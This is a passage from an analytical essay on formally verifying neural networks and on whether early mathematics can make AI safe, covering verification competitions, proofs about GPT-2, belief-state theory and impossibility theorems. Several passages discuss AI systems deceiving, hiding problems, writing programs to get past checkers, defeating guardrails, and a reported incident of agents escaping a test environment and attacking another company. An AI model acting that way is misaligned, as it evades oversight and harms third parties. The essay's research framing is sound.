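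The networks ranged from a few hundred weights to 138 million, the largest being an image classifier called VGGNet-16. The properties for that classifier cover changes to as little as a single pixel or as many as all 150,528 pixel values, and the average time limit was 20 minutes. Image classifiers with a few million weights had limits of 100 seconds per problem.

When the inputs are a few physical quantities, the properties tend to be about safety itself. One set of problems is about whether a controller keeps a system within its safety constraints from every state in a bounded region. The networks in this set have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and at most six inputs. Another set is about whether a network that plans power flows could badly violate the limits on voltage and on the load of transmission lines. For images, most of the properties are forms of local robustness, which require pictures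 close to a labelled picture to get the same label. These properties can be stated without defining a pedestrian or a traffic sign.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. An AI coding assistant wrote it over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

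These rates are weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose the problems also choose the networks and time limits, often with current tools in mind. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 1,551 of the main-track problems. A harder set uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The best of these labels 84% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 66% were proved to keep the correct label when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even with 1,000 seconds per picture, about 5% of the 60,000 checks on these classifiers did not finish.

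The proofs are also less secure than a proof in Lean, because they depend on the correctness of a large and fast program rather than a small trusted core. The competition's organisers usually do not know the right answer to a problem in advance. They counted incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, and found 94 from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. The organisers eventually want every tool to supply a proof that another program can check.

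Rounding also causes problems, as Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so the judges could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let a counterexample that depends on the tolerance overturn a proof. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, and that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic. The known conflicts in the competition arise very close to the boundary of a property, so the objection seems too strong for a proof that holds with a comfortable margin, though such a proof still needs an argument that rounding errors cannot exceed that margin.

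### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. They divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give the other tokens. It computes scores by multiplying quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies these products and the softmax as the main difficulties. Unlike a ReLU unit, neither becomes linear when the problem is split into two cases.

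The competition's own transformer problems illustrate that difficulty. Their designers used image classifiers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, replaced one standard component with a simpler one, and asked for robustness to changes of 1/255. The classifiers label only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Some recent progress is on individual components. Suppose a verifier has only a range for each attention score and must compute the softmax's worst possible effect on a weighted sum. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the worst case occurs when each score is at the top or bottom of its range. There are 2ⁿ such combinations for n scores, but they also prove that, after sorting, only about n need checking. With this bound, a verifier could certify more inputs to small attention networks that classify images of digits, clothing and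 everyday objects. They also prove that the ranges alone cannot give a tighter bound, so further progress requires information about how the scores vary together.

Two other papers from 2026 prove properties of pretrained language models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, study GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. One of the properties is that an attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token however the numbers that represent the text are changed within a small radius. They tested two first-layer heads that earlier researchers had found respond to repeated names. On 60 test sentences, with a very small radius, they could certify one head every time and the other in only 1.7% of cases. Looking at single inputs would not have revealed how fragile the second head is, so proofs of this kind can correct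 a claim about how a network works.

These proofs cover only tiny changes. The larger radii in the paper are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so changing one word would move the input outside the region. An exception is an experiment on the first layer of a much smaller model, BERT-tiny, where the region contains five paraphrases of a sentence. In that experiment, no head was certifiably stable in more than 57% of cases.

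Zhang and colleagues also report verifying GPT-2 small from end to end, which they believe nobody had done before. Their results beyond the first layer depend on an error term that they estimate by sampling and multiply by a safety factor of up to 2. They searched for counterexamples across 450 combinations of input and radius and found none. That is good evidence, but a sampled error term is weaker than a proved bound. On a model with 355 million weights, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

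Researchers often interpret a language model through a stand-in, a second network trained to imitate one part of the model using features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove bounds on how far the stand-in's output can differ from the output of the part it imitates, over a region that covers rewordings of a sentence. For GPT-2, the bounds get larger in later layers. Attacks that search for large differences also find larger ones there, so imprecise proof methods are not the only cause. Training a stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proved bound at one layer by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably survived rewording.

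Proofs about GPT-2 are limited partly by the model's own behavior, since its predicted next token changes for 21% of sentences when a single word is replaced by a synonym. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they build the input region for each layer from sample rewordings instead of carrying it through all the earlier layers. Their proofs therefore apply to one layer at a time.

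These results don't overturn Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, about the size of language models. A model with a trillion weights has about 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small.

### Compact proofs

A general-purpose verifier uses a network's structure and weights but no account of the algorithm the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that algorithm from the weights, and knowing it might make proofs much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies formal accounts of what networks compute.

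Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The goal was to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a global property, unlike local robustness. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check every one and compare the result with cleverer proofs.

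The networks use a simple method to find the largest number. The attention head weights each number about 3.4 times more than the number one below it, so the largest dominates, and the head then copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. In the matrix that determines attention, the strongest pattern is about 620 times stronger than the second strongest.

Gross and colleagues turned this account into 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a mathematical argument that a calculation always gives a valid lower bound, together with the calculation itself for a particular network. They measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation.

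| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid running through combinations of three, best version | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a property of one-layer networks of this type. Roughly speaking, the network is right on the input 17, 5, 40, 23 if it is right on every arrangement of 40, 17 and 23 that ends in 23, and on every such arrangement of 40, 5 and 23. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

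The shorter proof strategies depend on the rest of the account. Since attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers and assume the worst case among them. The refinement in the table addresses the same slack as the two-unit example. When a proof minimises two terms separately, it may use different values of a variable they share. If one term depends mainly on that variable, the proof can move the term's average into the other term before minimising. This doubles the proved accuracy, but it was possible only because the researchers knew which parts of the network barely vary.

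Gross and colleagues also counted the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained. Checking every input leaves about a billion, while the other strategies leave between 4,000 and 16,000, so better understanding went with shorter proofs. Among proofs of the same length, better understanding also went with tighter bounds. Strategies that relied on the attention matrix having a single dominant pattern proved a higher accuracy on networks whose matrix was closer to that pattern. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. Across strategies of different lengths, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds because the simplified account omits small parts of the network, and the proof has to allow for the largest error those parts could cause.

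That assumption leads to what they call compounding structureless noise. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have unrelated signs, their sum is typically around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 1. The gap grows much faster when errors also pass through several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting accuracy bound was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay below the worst case. They suggest, among other options, replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for the typical case, a weaker goal that the Alignment Research Center has since pursued.

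The advocate of formal methods who distinguished the two gaps in the previous section considers the paper roughly a negative result. In this view, it was the last real chance to verify networks themselves in the time available, and it achieved only slightly better than cubic complexity for a toy problem in a toy transformer. Anything similar for a leading model would take too much computation.

The conclusion seems right, but cubic growth is probably the lesser reason for it. The number of operations in the second strategy grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens instead of 64, and still only four positions, it would need about 10¹⁶ operations, which a modern graphics processor can perform in minutes. The larger obstacle is that the strategy depends on a property of one-layer networks and on an algorithm simple enough for people to work out. Gross and colleagues have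 no equivalent strategy for a network with dozens of layers, in which small errors have many more chances to compound.

On a more favourable reading, the proofs are valuable as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic account of a network, because an accurate account should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof. It cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method. Compact proofs would then give interpretability researchers feedback in a field where it is easy to believe an explanation because it sounds plausible. Testing explanations is a less ambitious goal than guaranteeing that a system is safe, and Gross and colleagues admit that their own proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

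### Scale and specification

Nearly all the difficulties so far are about scale: too many cases, bounds that are too loose, and too many layers. Even if a verifier could decide within a second whether any network has a given property, someone would still have to write that property down.

For a language model, the precondition would describe a set of token sequences, and the postcondition would constrain the model's next-token probabilities. Nobody has such a formula for "does not deceive". Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what is true, what the system represents as true, and what the reader will come to believe. What is true and what the reader will believe are facts outside the network. What the system represents as true may be somewhere in the weights and activations, but nobody can yet locate it precisely enough for a proof.

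One set of problems in the 2026 competition is close enough to honesty to illustrate the difficulty. Its designers point to European rules that require chatbots to disclose, when asked, that they are not human. They collected questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine, generated rewordings, and used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around each group of rewordings. The property to verify is that a network with 128 hidden units labels every point in the box "positive", meaning that it is a question of this kind.

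Tools can settle such problems within a 20-second limit. They prove that a small filter recognises a question. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, any rewording that falls outside the box, or the answer the chatbot then gives. The designers propose the networks only as filters for larger systems, and a verified filter could be useful in that role. But the specification leaves out the part of the problem that involves honesty.

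A second network trained to recognise deception could supply the missing definition. The proof would then show that the model never produces an output that the second network labels deceptive, but the second network can be wrong. If the search for outputs is thorough, any deceptive outputs that remain would be ones the second network fails to label. Another possibility is to prove that an internal feature associated with deception stays inactive, which is useful only if the feature reliably corresponds to deception. Ladner and Althoff's results are discouraging here. In one of their examples, a slight rewording that kept a sentence's meaning changed its dominant features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

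The two obstacles, scale and specification, require different kinds of work. Faster hardware, tighter bounds and AI-written tools such as Vibecheck all help with scale. Specifying deception requires either a better theory of the concept or a better understanding of what networks represent, and a faster verifier provides neither. Engineers can already write most of the specification for a controller with five physical inputs, so a thousandfold improvement in verification would let them prove the same kinds of safety property for much larger controllers. For a chatbot, the same improvement would mainly produce more proofs that small changes to the input don't change the output.

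## The argument that early mathematics becomes useful once its fit with neural networks is known

Mathematicians could start on a theory of deception today without touching a network. The general case for such early work runs roughly as follows:

1. A theorem applies to any system that meets its assumptions.
2. Some of the mathematics that researchers develop now will turn out to describe trained networks.
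3. This mathematics takes so long to develop that anyone who waits for the connection will finish too late.
4. Therefore the mathematics is worth developing before anyone knows whether it fits.

The first premise is true, but it supports the opposite conclusion just as well. If a theorem helps only with systems that meet its assumptions, and nobody knows which assumptions trained networks meet, it seems sensible to find that out first.

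A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a piece of mathematics costs c to develop, has probability p of fitting trained networks, and is worth V if it fits and is ready in time. Someone who starts now expects to gain pV − c. Someone who waits pays c only if the mathematics turns out to fit, but then finishes in time only with probability q, and so expects to gain p(qV − c). Starting now is better when

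p(1 − q)V > (1 − p)c.

The left side is the expected loss from being late, and the right side is the expected waste on mathematics that doesn't fit. If p is 10%, V has to be more than 18 times c when q is 50%, and more than 90 times c when q is 90%. The second premise is about p and the third is about q. The calculation leaves out the possibility that mathematics helps people discover how networks work.

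### Belief states in transformers

Computational mechanics is the best evidence for the second premise. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems and had published much of it by 2001, long before anyone built a transformer. It describes what an ideal predictor must track.

Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1. An observer knows the pattern but starts watching at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the machine must be about to print a random digit. If they are 1 and 0, it is equally likely to be about to print the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish the two cases, even though they give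 the same prediction for the next digit.

In general, the observer's belief is a row of probabilities η, one for each hidden state of the machine. After the symbol x appears, the new belief is

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1),

where Tₓ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state while printing x. The 1 is a column of ones, and dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For some machines, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

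In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such a machine's output would contain the same figure. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in its 64-dimensional activations. They found a plane on which the activations formed the predicted fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the figure collapsed to a point.

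A second process printed two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they differed. An ideal observer of this process can hold 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between these beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. For distances between next-digit predictions, the R² was only 0.31. So the network kept distinctions that would affect only its predictions of later digits, as the theory predicted.

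The theory does not determine where in a network to look for the beliefs, and for the second process they appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. A hand-built transformer had also solved the task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form depends on training, and no theorem had predicted it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) made more detailed predictions, including the attention pattern, but only after modifying the equations to respect the limits of attention. Still, it is hard to imagine anyone looking for that fractal without the theory, and advice to study networks first and do the mathematics afterwards overlooks this benefit.

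*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) later tested a numerical prediction. Its experiment combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A network could track every combination of their states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. The theory predicts that accounting for 95% of the variation in activations takes 135 dimensions in the first case and 10 in the second. The trained network settled at about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes were not truly independent, networks still began by tracking them separately and lost some accuracy as a result, which a theory of ideal prediction would not have led anyone to expect.

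Agreement is much weaker for realistic text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary text while an outside program pushed it towards one of eight unrelated features. The active feature changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-weight transformer on the text. An ideal observer who knew the whole procedure could name the active feature 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a linear readout of the transformer. The readout matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a control network, trained on text in which the feature could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41 on the same text. Most of the agreement therefore came from recognising the features, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring.

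Ordinary text has no planted variable, so nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a language model with 9 billion weights for groups of features arranged as the theory suggests, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the arrangement predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed the same test. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence.

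So the second premise holds for at least one theory, which fits toy networks closely and larger ones partly. But these results are about how networks represent text, and they have not yet made a deployed model safer.

### Measuring how many weights matter

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, has made the same journey with fewer numerical successes. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data pin down a network's weights. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the definition for the neighbourhood of a particular solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

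V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m a whole number.

If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That range has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is smaller, at 1/4. Adding a second weight that never affects the loss leaves λ unchanged, which is why λ is a better measure of complexity than the number of weights.

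For an ideal Bayesian learner with n data points, the theory compares solutions by nL + λ log n, where L is the loss and a lower total is better. When n is small, a simple solution can have the lower total despite its higher loss. As n grows, the first term dominates, so the theory predicts that the learner will learn in jumps, switching to more accurate, more complex solutions.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) calculates λ and the loss for solutions of a tiny network that has to store six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five of the features as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon has a higher λ because it constrains two more weights and one more bias, each of which adds a half. In experiments, ordinary gradient descent also moved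 from simple solutions with high loss to complex solutions with low loss. These results match the theory only in the order of the changes, because the theory's jumps occur as the amount of data grows, while those in training occur as the number of steps grows.

In larger networks, researchers can only estimate λ. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to disturb the trained weights at random, average the rise in loss, and multiply by a scale factor. For the loss w², this gives exactly 1/2. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses such estimates to divide the training of small transformers into stages, and compares the stages with separate measures of the networks' behaviour and internal structure. The estimates need careful calibration, and many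 of them come from points in training that are not minima, where the definition does not strictly apply. No one can calculate the true λ of a transformer to check them against. For now, the theory has given researchers a useful measure, which they judge by whether its changes coincide with changes they can observe in other ways.

### True bounds that explained nothing

Classical generalisation theory had a far longer head start. It tries to explain why a model that does well on its training data also does well on new data, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis published its founding theorem in 1971. In one simple version, if training chooses among H possible models using n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

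test error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This theorem applies to neural networks because its main assumption is only that the examples are independent draws from the same source. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the upper bound on the test error is about 1,500%.

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and three colleagues published *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, which left mathematicians much less reason to hope that a cleverer measure of capacity would give a better number. The five researchers replaced the labels on a standard set of 50,000 pictures in ten classes with random ones, then trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. The networks memorised every label, but on new pictures they could do no better than guessing,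 which is wrong 90% of the time. When trained on the true labels, the same networks classified most new pictures correctly.

Any bound that depends only on what the network is capable of learning must hold for both random and true labels. With random labels, the training error was 0 and the test error was 90%, so the bound's capacity term must be at least 90 percentage points. The same term applies with true labels, so the bound cannot guarantee better than guessing there. An explanation of why the network does better with true labels has to involve the data or the particular solution that training finds.

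In this case the theorem's assumptions held, but it still gave no useful information. To fit a network, a theorem must also use the quantities that govern what the network does. An experiment showed that capacity was the wrong quantity, which decades of proofs had not shown. Some of the mathematics was still useful, because in 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative bounds for small networks by adapting an existing branch of the theory to use the weights that training had found. They did this after the experiment had shown what to avoid, which is the right order according to the rival conclusion.

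### Turing, Shannon and the theories nobody remembers

Supporters of early theory often cite Turing, as Altair does, or Claude Shannon, whose 1948 theory of communication set limits that engineers took decades to reach. These examples prove that p is not zero, but they provide very little evidence about how large it is, because people remember them for having succeeded. A list of ten useful theories would look just as impressive whether they came from a thousand equally promising theories or from twenty. Computational mechanics and singular learning theory have the same weakness as evidence, since people discuss them in connection with neural networks because someone found a connection.

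The famous examples also differ from the work they are meant to support. Turing's 1936 paper answered the logical question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. Shannon worked for a telephone company on messages and noisy channels that engineers already knew well, so there was never much doubt that his mathematics would fit them. Neither tried to make a future machine safe by guessing what its theory would be. Turing's case suggests that useful mathematics can come from someone pursuing a different question, which is a reason to fund mathematics broadly but a weak reason to expect success from a programme aimed at AI safety.

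A fairer test would take a list of theories drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed and count how many later proved useful. MIRI's research agenda is such a list. Work on it produced results such as logical induction, a theory of how an ideal reasoner assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

### Theorems that need no experiment

Impossibility theorems are the strongest objection to the view that mathematics has to wait for experiments, because a proof that no method can do something also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet.

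Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the one that writers on AI safety cite most. It covers properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of this kind. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines a non-trivial property as one that is neither true of all programs nor false of all programs.

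No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever send a forbidden command. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then sends the forbidden command. The new program is unsafe exactly when P eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and misbehaves if it finds one. Certifying this program as safe would amount to proving Goldbach's conjecture.

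*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from this that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI that can run arbitrary programs is undecidable. But Rice's theorem is about a single procedure that has to work for all programs. It does not rule out a proof that a particular program is safe, as Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. For example, a program that starts at 0 and adds 2 forever never prints an odd number, because it starts with an even number and adding 2 to an even number gives another. This two-step proof covers infinitely many steps of the program. Kang and Kim recommend building systems so that they have a safety proof before deployment, instead of building them first and looking for a proof afterwards.

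Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reach a similar conclusion. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and propose building systems from parts with proven properties. The simplest design in their 2024 preprint puts a judge program after the model. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. Provided that the model always finishes its computation, the combined system provably never produces anything the judge rejects. The remaining difficulty is writing the judge, which is again the problem of specification.

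Programmers already rely on this way around the theorem. Pérez-Acle describes a checker called eBPF, which lets small programs run in the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe, and which rejects some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle also tried simple time-limited tests on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". This is reassuring about accidents, but less reassuring about a capable system that writes its programs to get past the checker.

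Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always ends after a fixed number of operations. Someone could in principle check all the possible inputs, so the obstacle is the amount of computation required, as the NP-completeness of ReLU verification illustrates. The theorem becomes relevant again when a language model runs in a loop and writes its own programs, unless somebody imposes a time limit. Pérez-Acle proves that even with a time limit, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as that limit on some programs.

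A more recent theorem received wider publicity. In May 2026, *IEEE Security & Privacy* published *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The article extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails that block harmful requests to AI systems. In a June news release, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust, and that some prompt will always defeat them.

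The proof in Vassilev's 2025 preprint establishes a different result, using an argument by Gregory Chaitin about the shortest program that prints a given text. Suppose a checker accepted a proof that no program of a million bits or fewer prints a certain forbidden prompt x. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found that one, and print x. Apart from the search instructions, it would need only about 20 bits to store the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. This would contradict the proof it found, so no such proof exists, even though there are infinitely many prompts that no program of a million bits or fewer prints.

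The argument about program lengths is sound, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev's proof lacks the further step needed to show that some harmful prompt gets through. No valid proof could show this for every filter, because a filter that blocks all prompts is useless but impossible to evade. NIST's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails, and prepare to recover quickly from failures. This is good advice, but long experience of people getting round guardrails supports it better than the theorem does.

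*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from similar mathematics. No fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour above some level of complexity, so each behaviour should come with its own proof. Like the work of Melo and colleagues, this redirects effort towards systems designed to be checked.

Impossibility theorems do give some support to early mathematics. Turing's result applied to computers as soon as they existed, and it has saved people from looking for a universal checker. Someone still has to check whether such a theorem covers a given system, but an engineer can often do this by reading the system's design, for example to see whether it can run arbitrary programs without a time limit. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, found that some were too specific or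 relied on unstated assumptions that limited their application. These theorems can be proved without experiments, but their relevance to a given system still depends on whether they fit it.

### Whether waiting would be too late

The third premise is about time. Theory could follow at its own pace if engineers could make AI safe by building systems, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that people should plan for the case where this trial and error fails. Extra effort matters most there, because humanity probably survives anyway if trial and error works.

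Wentworth describes several ways it could fail. Engineers may train a system to hide its problems. A manager who rewards programmers for reducing error messages will get software that fails silently, and Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval has the same effect. People may also not know what to ask. Someone could use AI to design a cheap fusion generator, test it thoroughly and publish the plans without asking whether it can be turned into a bomb. Feedback can also come too slowly, as with leaded petrol, whose effects on whole populations took decades to measure. Some goals are also hard to measure. It is easier to find out by experiment what changes someone's mind than what helps them see the truth.

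These are good reasons to expect testing to miss things. Kang and Kim discuss a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI itself had tested and validated. The agents combined weaknesses that nobody knew about, then went on to attack the company Hugging Face. No finite list of passed tests could have ruled this out. But people discovered the failure and could learn from it, so it was not the kind of failure that ends trial and error.

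Wentworth's examples are weaker evidence that mathematics is the remedy. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton publicly opposed leaded petrol because of what doctors had learned from lead poisoning in factories. Her warning drew on experience in a related setting and didn't require a theorem. The conditions that make trial and error fail can also make theory fail. For example, a researcher who doesn't know what to ask about a fusion generator will also omit the corresponding requirements from its specification.

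*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), whose author also proposed a way to train AI to accept correction, replies by imagining a closely watched system about as capable as a large team of very clever people. The system behaves well in training but has somewhat flawed values. The author guesses that the project has a 25% chance of being ruined by sudden gains in ability, a 50% chance of being ruined by deception, and a 70% chance of being ruined by confusion about the goal. Careful iteration would then succeed about 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 11% of the time, which is poor but not hopeless. Wentworth answered that training rewards outputs that look right and puts no direct pressure on the thinking behind them. Wentworth added that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually turn out not to be measuring what they think.

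That is a fair warning, but the research on belief states suggests that careful experimenters can heed it by testing their first results further. Jerpelea's R² of 0.49 would have been misleading on its own, and the control network showed by how much. Jerpelea also found at first that the network's average activations for the eight features formed a neat ring. The ring could have been left over from the preceding text, because each feature always followed one of its neighbours. Removing that influence made the obvious ring disappear, but a more specific test found that the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

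Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a stronger reason for urgency in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because a sufficiently powerful system that fails may leave nobody able to try again. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed but denied that people can learn nothing from experiments before that point. This matters for the third premise because, although a single critical attempt makes it important to have good theory beforehand, the theory can still develop alongside experiments on weaker systems. Yudkowsky's argument requires developing theory without such experiments only if weaker systems differ so much from the critical one that no lessons carry over. In that case, it is hard to see how anyone could establish the theory's fit either.

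The premise also requires the mathematics to be slow. Fourteen years passed between Watanabe's book and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which proposed the version of λ that researchers now estimate in networks. But AI is making proofs much easier to produce, and Kang and Kim report that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. This affects both sides of the inequality. A lower c reduces the waste from proving theorems that don't fit, which favours starting now. But faster proofs also raise q, the chance that someone who waits will still finish in time. As q approaches 1, the left side approaches zero, so waiting is better unless c is also close to zero.

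Choosing the right definitions may stay slow, and this is now the strongest reason to start early. But generalisation theorists chose wrongly, relying on capacity for decades until an experiment exposed the mistake. Researchers who begin with definitions and have no network to test them on could build on a similar error for years.

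## The argument that research without fast feedback leads to self-deception

The theorists who relied on capacity made no mistakes in their proofs, and many able people checked them. Critics of early mathematics think that this kind of error is normal in research that nothing outside the researchers can correct. Their argument has four premises:

1. A long chain of reasoning accumulates errors.
2. The author of the chain is a poor judge of whether it contains any.
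3. Tests that don't depend on the author's judgement remove errors.
4. Mathematics with no connection to real systems has no such tests.

If all four are true, researchers in such a field will tend to grow confident in false or irrelevant conclusions without finding out. They lack a feedback loop, in which they would make a claim, test it against something outside their own judgement, and correct it.

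### How errors accumulate

This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises combine. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a test catches 80% of the errors and the author corrects them, each step is wrong 1% of the time instead of 5%. The chance that all 20 are right then rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

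The critics need the second premise because an author who could catch the same errors alone would hardly need the test. An author who catches only 20% of them reaches 0.96²⁰, or 44%. Such a low catch rate is plausible because people reread their arguments with the same assumptions they had when they wrote them.

The speed of feedback also matters. Suppose a perfect test shows whether there is an error but not where it is, so the author has to redo every step since the last test. Getting a 20-step argument right will then take about 56 steps of work on average if the author tests only at the end, and about 26 if they test after every five steps. For a 60-step argument, the figures are about 1,300 and 78.

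These numbers overstate the risk in one respect, because they are calculated as if a mistake in any step left the conclusion unsupported. Researchers often have several partly separate reasons for believing something, and a mistake in one may leave the others intact.

The machine learning researcher Beren Millidge made a version of this argument in 2022, saying that pure reasoning was very unlikely to solve alignment. Many people thought researchers had to solve it in advance, mostly by reasoning, because nobody could safely experiment on an AGI. Millidge accepted that such experiments would be dangerous. But he said that at each step in an argument there are a huge number of valid next moves, so even someone who never makes a mistake may not find the useful ones. In practice, the premises are uncertain and people do make mistakes. Without correction, he argued, a chain of reasoning soon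 goes wrong, and the only remedy is to start over.

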